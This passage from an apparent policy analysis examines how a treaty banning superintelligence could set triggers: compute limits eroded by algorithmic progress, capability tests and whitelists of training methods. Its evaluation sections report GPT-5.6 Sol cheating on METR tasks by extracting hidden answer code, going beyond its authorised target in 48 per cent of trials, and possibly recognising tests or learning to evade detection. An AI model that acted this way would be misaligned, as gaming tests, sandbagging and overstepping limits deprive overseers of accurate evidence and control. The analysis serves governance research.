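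The constants in the equation are also specific to one combination of algorithms and data. When developers find a better combination, the old curve no longer applies. The institute thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt actually froze methods and data, but a drafter has to choose the first limit while both are changing.

### How a fixed limit decays

Suppose that the computation needed for some ability falls by a factor of g every year. An ability that takes C FLOP now will take C/g in a year's time and C/g<sup>t</sup> after t years. If a limit of L FLOP only just keeps that ability out of reach today, then after t years the limit that gives the same protection is

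L / g<sup>t</sup>

If governments instead leave the limit at L, a developer who obeys it will, after time t, be able to do what takes L × g<sup>t</sup> FLOP today. The compute requirement will fall a hundredfold, from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, when t reaches log 100 / log g.

Researchers disagree about g. *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts the historical figure at about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 6, with a range from 2 to 50. Aaron Scher, who helped write the treaty draft, got 16 or 60 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), depending on how he averaged his results.

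| Yearly factor g | Source | FLOP today that a 10<sup>24</sup> run would match after two years | Years until 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP does what 10<sup>24</sup> does today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 9×10<sup>24</sup> | 4.2 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 3.6×10<sup>25</sup> | 2.6 |
| 16 | Scher, median | 2.6×10<sup>26</sup> | 1.7 |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 3.6×10<sup>27</sup> | 1.1 |

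Even the slowest of these rates would soon use up the draft's buffer, the fourfold gap between its limit and DeepSeek-R1. The gap closes in about 15 months at 3× a year and in about nine months at 6×. If the agreement took effect two years after the limit was chosen, it would probably allow models better than R1 from the first day.

### What the estimates measure

The 3× figure describes language models from 2012 to 2023. To calculate it, the researchers replaced N and D in the scaling law with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, as if better methods made the model and dataset larger. They then worked out how much less computation a developer needs each year to reach the same prediction error. The figure covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the techniques that produced reasoning models.

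The estimate is also less certain than people who quote it tend to suggest. Anson Ho, who worked on it, gives an updated interval of 1.5× to 64× in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He also reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the calculation assumes every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower, and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

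Ho and colleagues based the 6× estimate on test scores instead of prediction error. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then estimated how much capability rises with computation when the methods stay the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms and data. Their estimate of the effect of computation is weak because, as Scher observes, it comes from only twelve models in Meta's Llama series. This is largely why the range is so wide.

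Scher used a simpler method. For each of a dozen score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, he tracked the smallest amount of training computation that any model had needed to reach it. Between 2023 and 2025, that amount fell by between about 2× and about 30,000× a year, depending on the level. At the level with the fastest fall, Grok 3 set the first record with an enormous amount of computation, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it with far less about a week later, too soon for algorithmic progress to explain the difference. Still, when Scher removed Grok 3 and another suspected outlier, the median stayed at 16× a year and the weighted average only fell to 44×. He guesses that the overall rate is 20× a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×.

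A commenter on Scher's post thought the method unreliable, and added that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. Reasoning models also appear to need less computation on this measure because they shift some of it from training to inference. But Scher and the commenter made similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Scher predicted that a year later somebody would match its score with about 1.9×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and the commenter predicted about 3×10<sup>23</sup>, which is still a thirteenfold fall.

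Much of the gap between 3× and 60× arises because Scher measured "catch-up", the speed at which developers reduce the computation needed to reach an existing level of ability. Followers know that the level can be reached, and they can distil a stronger model or have it write their training data. Ho cites the early example of DistilBERT, a distilled model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training computation. None of this helps much in reaching a level that nobody has reached, such as superintelligence, because no model at that level exists to distil.

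The right g depends on which ability the limit is meant to block. If the aim is to stop more people from training models as good as today's best, for instance at helping to design weapons, g should be the catch-up rate. For superintelligence, a slower rate makes more sense, though 3× a year is probably too slow because it ignores post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×, citing a 2024 study. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho's guess, counting all training computation, is 10×, with an 80 per cent range of 2× to 50×. A drafter could reasonably plan for 10×, which means a hundredfold fall in two years, but should expect the true rate to differ.

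### Does a limit slow its own decay?

All these figures come from a period when developers used several times more computation each year, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports that the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times more efficient than the older LSTM design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3×10<sup>16</sup>. If the trend continued to 10<sup>23</sup>, the total gain from modern methods would exceed 20,000 times. On this account, most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from just two changes that help more at larger scale: the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

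If that is right, a compute limit also slows algorithmic progress, because it blocks gains that appear only in larger runs. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would then lose its effectiveness more slowly than the table suggests. This is probably the best argument that a compute limit could work for a long time with few other measures.

However, the experiments only went up to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so the claim about 10<sup>23</sup> extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude. They also didn't test improvements in data or post-training. Ho suspects that better data explains most of the recent progress, and notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. Some data improvements might also depend on scale, but nobody has shown that they do. It would therefore be wrong to assume that the historical rate will always hold, but a treaty shouldn't rely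 on it falling either.

### Where lowering the limit ends

A drafter could write the decay formula into the text and let the monitor lower the limit automatically, but somebody would still have to supply g. After two years, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would become 1.1×10<sup>23</sup> if g is 3 and 2.8×10<sup>20</sup> if g is 60. A single H100 at full speed would exceed the lower figure in a little over three days. If the limit falls too slowly, dangerous runs become legal, and if it falls too fast, the monitor starts shutting down student projects.

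Even with the right schedule, the limit eventually affects ordinary people. If it fell a hundredfold, the ban would begin at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in about a week. The reporting threshold would be 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which one H100 can perform in 28 hours. A small university laboratory would need permission for routine experiments.

The limit on unmonitored equipment has to shrink as well, because a hidden cluster can do more as methods improve. If methods improve 3× a year, one H100 could do the work of sixteen after two and a half years. At 10× a year, this would take 14 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar also grows about 1.3× a year. Together with 3× from better methods, this would reduce the cost of a million-dollar training run to roughly $3,300 in 4.2 years.

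Scher and colleagues expect that, if progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't know whether anyone could monitor all of these computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Barnett similarly concludes that limits on computation would probably become unworkable once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

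This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as computation. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to keep the required computation from falling. They also worry about sudden jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of progress at the historical rate. A jump might come with little warning, leaving governments less time to lower the limit than steady progress would. An entirely different way of building AI might need so little computation that no limit would catch it.

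### If the restrictions only partly work

A research ban can be useful without stopping all progress. If it halves the pace, developers need two years to make one year's progress, so the yearly factor becomes the square root of g. In general, a ban that cuts the pace by a share s turns g into g<sup>1−s</sup>. Halving the pace doubles the time before a hundredfold fall, from 4.2 years to 8.4 at the historical rate, and from two years to four if g is 10.

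That is a real gain, but the draft may have to last for decades. Suppose governments want a twenty-year halt and are willing to lower the limit a hundredfold over that time, but no further. The required computation could then fall by a factor of only about 1.26 a year. The ban would have to cut the pace by 79 per cent if the unrestricted rate is 3× a year, 90 per cent if it is 10× and 94 per cent if it is 60×. A ban that is only fairly effective would therefore delay by years the point at which the limit covers small laboratories, but would not prevent it.

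A ban might be very effective, because research would lose its funding, journals and large experiments, and most researchers want to obey the law. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. But a small secret group could still find one very good idea, and the average pace of research is a poor guide to how often that would happen. Barnett warns that a state that refuses to let inspectors into its military data centres might also hide a research programme. Restrictions on human researchers would also matter much less if AI systems could do the research.

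Secret progress also makes it hard to know when to lower the limit. Scher and colleagues hope that monitoring medium-sized runs, between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would keep the authorities "(somewhat) up to date" with any progress made despite the ban. But developers in that range may use only approved methods and must hand over their code. Someone with a forbidden method would have good reason not to apply, and could test it in smaller runs that nobody monitors. The authorities would mostly learn about violations from defectors and spies, or because the violators were careless.

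Barnett, who also works at MIRI, considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and warns that governments may learn only afterwards that they have passed a point of no return. He concludes that they would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That timescale fits the fastest estimates. If the required computation falls by a factor of 60 each year, it falls tenfold in less than seven months, whereas at a factor of 3 a tenfold fall takes over two years. A compute limit without a research ban could therefore still be useful to a government that wants a short pause, for instance to test existing models or negotiate a better arrangement.

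A longer halt would require governments to choose between watching researchers and watching computers. The less successfully they restrict research, the smaller the computers the monitor has to cover.

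## Testing what a system can do

A compute limit applies to every large training run, including runs that would produce a harmless model. A capability trigger would apply only to models that can do something dangerous, such as designing a pathogen or carrying out AI research without human help. This kind of trigger comes closest to the ban's target, because people want to prohibit superintelligence for what it could do. A capability trigger also remains valid as algorithms improve. If developers learn to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, a good test will still detect the danger.

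The test comes only after training, when the model's parameters already exist and someone can copy them. Scher and colleagues settled for counting operations for this reason.

### Testing before training ends

Developers save copies of a model's parameters at intervals during training, partly so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Each copy, or checkpoint, is a working model that somebody can test while the run continues. Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft lets the coalition's technical agency ask for checkpoints during an approved run, including the final model. If the agency finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause to that run, or to a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe.

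Human officials could use the word "worrisome" as a standard, which would let them react to something nobody foresaw. An automated monitor would need a list of tests and the scores that should trigger a pause, but the draft leaves these details to an unwritten annex.

The monitor would also need a testing schedule. Suppose a developer trains a model up to the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent use, which takes about 29 days. If the monitor tests a checkpoint at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and again each time the total doubles, it will run seven tests, the last at 6.4×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The developer then trains for another ten days without another test. Daily tests would shorten the gap but cost more.

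Early checkpoints can also look weaker than they are, because a model that has only been pre-trained may do badly at long tasks that it could manage after a few days of post-training. The tester would have to do some of that post-training first. And a pause only stops the model from improving further, since the checkpoint that prompted it already exists. Testing during training therefore reduces the delay but does not remove it.

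### Definitions of AGI as tests

The monitor must be told which abilities to look for, and these could come from a published definition of AGI. Without an agreed definition, well-informed people disagree about whether a system is AGI even when they can all use it. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, posted that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hours later, the AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

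*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates AI systems by comparing them with people. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, an "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that general systems of about 2024 were only Emerging on this scale. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the 2025 update of the original paper still didn't rate any general system as Competent.

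A monitor could calculate a system's percentile, which is the share of people the system outperforms. But it couldn't choose the tasks, or decide how many a system must do well to count as competent at "most" of them. Morris and colleagues left the choice of tasks to a "living benchmark" that researchers had yet to create.

Several of the same researchers have since proposed a way to collect the missing data. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. The researchers would give the same tests, under the same conditions, to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The tests would be private so that developers couldn't train on the answers, and an independent party would audit the results. They don't think existing benchmarks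 are good enough, because many are public and they have large gaps in areas such as attention and learning.

They also prefer the 99th percentile to requiring the system to beat everyone in the sample, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. But in a sample of 500, the best five people would determine even the 99th percentile, so a ban with its limit there would depend on who happened to volunteer.

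*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI system a single score that a monitor could compare with a limit. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it adapts tests that psychologists use on people. Ten abilities each contribute 10 per cent of the score, and 100 per cent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

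However, Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset". People grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and different graders may reach different totals. This is sensible for research, because developers can't train for a test that hasn't been chosen yet, but it is less suitable for a monitor, which has to reach the same answer every time. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the weights and the pass mark were discretionary choices, although the theory of human abilities behind them predates modern AI. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable.

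These definitions have a more serious problem as triggers, which is that a system has to do well at everything to qualify. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) puts this requirement in a form that software could apply. For each family of abilities f, such as reasoning or memory, F<sub>f</sub> is the system's worst score on any of the chosen sets of tests. The system reaches a given level only if

F<sub>f</sub> ≥ θ<sub>f</sub> for every family f

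where θ<sub>f</sub> is the pass mark for that family. One failure is enough to keep a system below the level. That is prudent when researchers are deciding whether to call something an AGI, but in a ban it would let a developer stay legal by leaving out one ability. A model with perfect scores in everything except long-term memory would get 90 per cent from Hendrycks and colleagues, so it wouldn't count as an AGI, even if it could take down a power grid. The definition in *Keep the Future Human*, which requires high autonomy, generality and intelligence together, has the same weakness.

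A trigger for a ban should use the system's best score in each dangerous ability, and stop the system if any one score reaches the limit for that ability. The monitor then needs a list of dangerous abilities instead of a definition of general intelligence.

The MIRI draft defines ASI as an AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition at least concerns danger, but nobody can test it safely, because the only conclusive result would be the catastrophe itself. A tester could ask the system for a plan, but would then have to judge whether the plan would work, which is hard if the system is much cleverer than the tester. Trying the plan in a simulation would show only whether it works in the simulation. Testers could measure components of the ability, such as breaking into computers or deceiving people, but each component is another proxy, and somebody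 has to decide how many of them make a system an ASI.

### One model, several scores

Even when people agree on which ability to measure and which test to use, the score depends heavily on how the tester runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The score depends partly on how many actions the player uses. Humans can solve all of the games. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

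The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Adapter harness, 34 points above its best Standard result.

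ARC Prize publishes both results because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. The higher result is more relevant to a ban, since anyone who wanted to use a dangerous model would choose the better harness. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, but they acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it. A legal model could become a prohibited system when somebody writes a better harness, and a compute trigger would not detect the change because it involves no training.

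Scoring rules can make as much difference as the harness. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". It gives the model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A ten-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person ten hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

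METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but left so little data that the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

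Suppose that a ban had prohibited any system that scored at least 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 or had a time horizon of at least 40 hours, a normal working week:

| Model and test | Set-up or scoring rule | Result | What the monitor would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness, medium effort | 38.6% | Allow it |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness, maximum effort | 62.7% | Stop it |
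| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Provider Adapter, high effort | 99.9% | Stop it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | Cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | Allow it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | Attempts with cheating discarded | 71 hours | Stop it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | Cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Stop it |

A lower limit wouldn't solve the problem. By the 11.3-hour figure, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A limit just above 11.3 hours could therefore have stopped Mythos and allowed Sol, though nobody knows which is more capable.

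The right way to score cheating depends on what the ban is meant to prevent. METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring whether a model can do a programmer's job as instructed. But a model that finds and exploits a flaw in the test environment has shown some skill at hacking, and a monitor looking for dangerous cyber abilities should count that as evidence. The drafter has to settle this in advance, because the monitor can't infer it from the word "success".

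### Why a low score proves little

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists reliable evaluation among the field's unsolved technical problems. Three of the difficulties with evaluation are especially important for a ban.

One problem is saturation, which occurs when models reach the top of a test's scale. OpenAI says that Astra has saturated ARC-AGI-3, the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (98 per cent), and ExploitBench (100 per cent). A saturated test can still work as a trigger. If a perfect score on a hacking test already indicates an unacceptable danger, the monitor doesn't need to know how much further the model could go. But enforcing a ban on superintelligence requires detecting abilities above today's frontier, and a test that Astra has saturated can't distinguish Astra from a far more capable system.

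ARC Prize designs each new generation of its test to measure what AI still can't do, so a legal definition that always referred to the newest version would keep raising the threshold above the models the ban was supposed to stop. ARC Prize also said, before Astra's result, that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

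Another difficulty is weak elicitation, in which testers fail to get the model's best performance. GPT-5.6 Sol originally did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled the score. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

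A monitor that relied on the official harness would have underestimated Sol threefold, even though no one was trying to deceive it. OpenAI had a commercial reason to publish the higher score, but a developer who discovered such settings under a ban would have a good reason to keep quiet about them. The monitor's testers would then have to find the settings themselves.

Finally, models may recognise that they are being tested. METR observed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment to a substantial degree. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could deliberately underperform, so a low score would not show that it lacked the ability.

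Tests of behaviour, which the MIRI draft's pause clause also covers, have a related problem. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in 0 per cent. This may be a real improvement, but METR had warned in June that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks that telling the two explanations apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which testers don't normally get before a release.

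### Who decides that a threshold is met

AI companies already use capability thresholds in their safety policies, relying on human judgement where the wording is imprecise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserves its highest level, "Critical", for abilities that could create new ways of causing severe harm. In cybersecurity, the 2025 version applies this level to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A machine could verify a particular break-in, but somebody would have to specify how many systems count as "many" and how good their defences must be.

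In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later, with the full cyber abilities restricted to a small group of testers. Reaching the threshold led to extra safeguards instead of a halt, much as the compute thresholds in existing law impose duties. This suggests that a company will sometimes declare a threshold met even when that is inconvenient. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether its own model had reached it and chose what would follow.

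Outside assessors have limited influence. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement because it didn't believe the model could fully automate AI research. Since its own measurement had failed, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the general trend in AI progress. This expert judgement is reasonable, but a monitor couldn't repeat it as a procedure. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

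Anthropic sets one of its thresholds at a twofold acceleration of AI research. This is less exact than it sounds, because applying it requires estimating how fast research would have gone without AI's help. If the computation needed to reach a given level of performance would otherwise fall by a factor of three each year, doubling the pace of research would make it fall by a factor of nine. Both rates are well within the range of existing estimates for ordinary progress, so research could double in speed without anyone being able to prove it. Here too, the company decides whether it has reached the threshold.

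### International red lines

Some campaigners want governments to agree on capability limits that no developer may cross. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to reach an international agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, but left the choice of limits to them. Some of its examples concern how people use AI, such as giving it control of nuclear weapons, and testing a model could not enforce those limits. Others concern what a system can do, such as copying itself without human approval.

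Hendrycks and colleagues define several dangerous types of AI that could serve as red lines of the latter kind, and these vary a great deal in how easily a machine could score them:

- A "Cyberwarfare AI" can design and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure. Testers can build an isolated copy of a network, and software can check whether the attack succeeded.
- A "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Nobody should run the full test, so testers would have to rely on written questions or harmless organisms.
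- A "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. No test of finite length can establish "indefinitely", so the text would need a period, such as 30 days.
- A "Recursive AI" can conduct all of AI research and development by itself and produce markedly more advanced systems. A system that passed the full test would have created the very thing that the ban is meant to prevent.

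Separate limits like these suit a ban better than a definition of AGI, because crossing any one of them would be enough to violate it. But for three of the four, the monitor would have to stop the system at a lower score on a partial test, and the drafters would have to guess how much lower.

### Testing after a compute trigger

Capability tests are most useful after a compute trigger has selected which training runs to examine. Full testing is too expensive for every small model. ARC Prize reports that each run of ARC-AGI-3 on Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. A monitor would need many other tests as well. A compute trigger also gives the monitor a reason to demand access before the model is finished.

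To make the second test automatic, the text would have to name the tests, the harness, the level of reasoning effort and the treatment of cheating. It should count the highest score testers obtain in any permitted set-up, since that is closest to what a determined user could achieve. It also has to specify how to handle statistical uncertainty. With cheating counted as failure, METR's confidence interval for Sol runs from 5 to 40 hours, so Sol would still reach a 40-hour limit if the rule used the upper end of the interval. Using the upper end is safer, but it would also stop weaker models whenever the measurements were imprecise.

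High scores should carry more weight than low ones. Barring cheating or leaked answers, a high score shows that the system has the tested ability. A low score may only show that the testers used the wrong settings or that the model held back. The monitor should therefore be able to pause a run under the compute limit because of a high score, as Scher and colleagues propose, but should not let a run exceed the limit because of a low one. A developer who hid a model's abilities could then avoid a pause but not gain permission for a larger run.

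## Banning by architecture or training method

Capability tests require a trained model, but developers write the training code before a run starts. A monitor with access to that code could check the planned architecture and training method and block a prohibited run before it begins. A rule based on these features also doesn't depend on how much computation a run uses, so it could stop a dangerous technique that needs very little.

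A ban on architectures or training methods can either list the forbidden techniques and allow everything else, or list the permitted techniques (a whitelist) and forbid everything else. A drafter can make both lists give the same results for existing techniques, but they treat new ones differently. If a researcher discovers a new way for models to learn from experience, a monitor using a list of forbidden techniques allows developers to use it until somebody adds it to the list, while a monitor using a whitelist blocks it until somebody approves it.

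Governments usually prefer to list what they forbid, because most inventions are harmless and they can ban the harmful ones later. That reasoning fails if one of the harmful ones could produce a superintelligence. A whitelist, which allows only approved methods, also blocks harmless improvements, such as a better way to train models that read medical scans, until an official approves them.

### The whitelist in the MIRI draft

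The MIRI draft uses a whitelist for training and something closer to a list of forbidden methods for research. A training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the coalition's technical agency maintains, and inspectors check the code against it. The article on research restricts types of work, such as developing methods that would let developers spread training across unmonitored sites. The whitelist helps enforce these restrictions, because an unknown technique in the code of a permitted run is evidence that somebody has done forbidden research.

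An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no whitelist of techniques in its articles on definitions and training. It also lets a developer proceed if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. The later draft requires written approval and allows only listed techniques.

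Scher and colleagues don't give any entries for the whitelist, and its effect would depend heavily on how specific they are. DeepSeek-V3 is a transformer, but its developers redesigned the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, to use less memory. They also found a new way to balance work among the model's expert subnetworks and trained the model to predict more than one token at a time. An entry that just read "transformer" would permit all of these changes, and so would leave room for real algorithmic progress. An exact description of the standard transformer would exclude them, and developers would have to ask permission for even trivial changes.

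Approving each ingredient also doesn't control what developers can make by combining them. DeepSeek built R1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The technique is decades old, and by 2023 companies commonly used it to make chatbots more helpful. DeepSeek applied it to mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and the model learned to reason at length. Anthony Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* that R1 needed no particular "special sauce". A 2023 whitelist would have permitted R1 if it included "reinforcement learning", but would have blocked it if it included only "reinforcement learning from human ratings".

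An automated monitor would work best with very exact entries. It could check that a program is identical to an approved version and that its settings are within approved ranges, rather than decide whether the program counts as a transformer. Security software already uses this kind of check to control which programs can run on a computer. The monitor would also have to verify that the approved code was the code that ran. *Keep the Future Human* describes "attested training", in which the hardware helps to produce a cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation behind a model. Scher and colleagues suggest rerunning declared work to see whether the declaration was accurate. Their draft also lets the agency approve some small changes in advance, so that developers don't have to seek approval for each one.

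Data is harder to whitelist than code, because almost every project uses a new dataset. An agency couldn't approve every dataset by name, and a general entry such as "mathematical text" would cover both school exercises and the recorded reasoning of a stronger model. Even if the code never changed, a developer could improve a model substantially by choosing better data.

### "Or other search/learning methods"

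Article II of the draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Gradient-based methods, the standard kind, calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. The word "other" extends the definition to methods such as genetic algorithms, which make random variations of a model, keep the best ones and repeat. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the limits just by switching optimisation methods.

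However, the draft describes parameters as specifications of how information moves through a neural network. A program that isn't a neural network has no parameters in this sense, so on a literal reading nobody can carry out a "training run" on it. If somebody used a genetic algorithm to evolve ordinary computer code until it became highly intelligent, the FLOP limits would never apply, however much computation the search used. Article I still prohibits developing superintelligence "by any means", and a human inspector would probably rely on that, but an automated monitor can't apply it. Drafters could close the gap by extending "parameters" to any code or data that an automated search selects. The wider wording would also cover some scientific and engineering software, which the text would have to exempt.

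The draft separately defines the "methods used to create frontier models". They include architectures, optimisers, ways of curating and generating data, ways of dividing work among chips, and training algorithms. A final sentence leaves the list open by noting that people may create new methods. The definition excludes anything that doesn't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. This is sensible, since otherwise anyone who wrote instructions for a chatbot would be using a frontier method. But the definition also excludes harnesses, and techniques that get better answers by having a finished model reason for longer. The commentary on the draft's article about research, however, counts better inference algorithms among the advances to prohibit, so the draft would restrict research on them but not their use.

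Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad. They adapted it from a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. A broad definition does little harm in a whistleblower law, because at worst it protects a few extra employees.

They kept the definition broad because an agreement that named only machine learning might encourage researchers to race towards superintelligence using other kinds of AI that the wording didn't cover. The alternatives they mention include AI inspired by the brain and symbolic AI, an older approach in which people write the rules that the program follows. They think a few researchers with ordinary hardware might be enough to develop such an alternative. A broad definition makes that work illegal, but it doesn't help a monitor in a data centre find it.

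### Three changes of method

A list of banned training methods can quickly go out of date. In the mid-2010s, many leading AI systems learned from examples that people had labelled, and others learned to play games by reinforcement learning. A drafter in 2017 might have banned large-scale use of both methods. Developers then turned to self-supervised pre-training, in which a model learns to predict missing parts of its data without human labels. OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way in 2020, and the 2017 ban would have allowed it. A 2017 whitelist of permitted methods would have blocked GPT-3, but also the much smaller language models that improved web search.

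Suppose the drafter had updated the list in 2023 to forbid large-scale self-supervised pre-training. The next big change was reinforcement learning on pre-trained models, which produced OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 four months later. A developer who downloads an existing model can do this without any pre-training. The MIRI wording covers it because it names reinforcement learning and separately caps post-training. But Scher and colleagues wrote that wording in 2025, when o1 and R1 were already well known in the field, so it doesn't show that they could have anticipated the change.

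Developers were also starting to use much more computation at inference, which a list of training methods doesn't cover. *Keep the Future Human* estimates that OpenAI's o3 used between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP on each puzzle in an earlier version of the ARC-AGI test. A competent person could solve one in 10 to 100 seconds. At 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a single puzzle would have taken as much computation as a training run that needs approval under the MIRI draft.

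Aguirre would cap the rate of inference at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, about the rate he thinks o3 would have needed to solve the puzzles at human speed. The cap applies whatever technique the model uses. It would probably have worked better for this change than any list of methods, even a whitelist, because most of the techniques involved were already in use on a smaller scale.

### Legal definitions that named a method

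Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by training method. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision, contain at least tens of billions of parameters, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify to do so.

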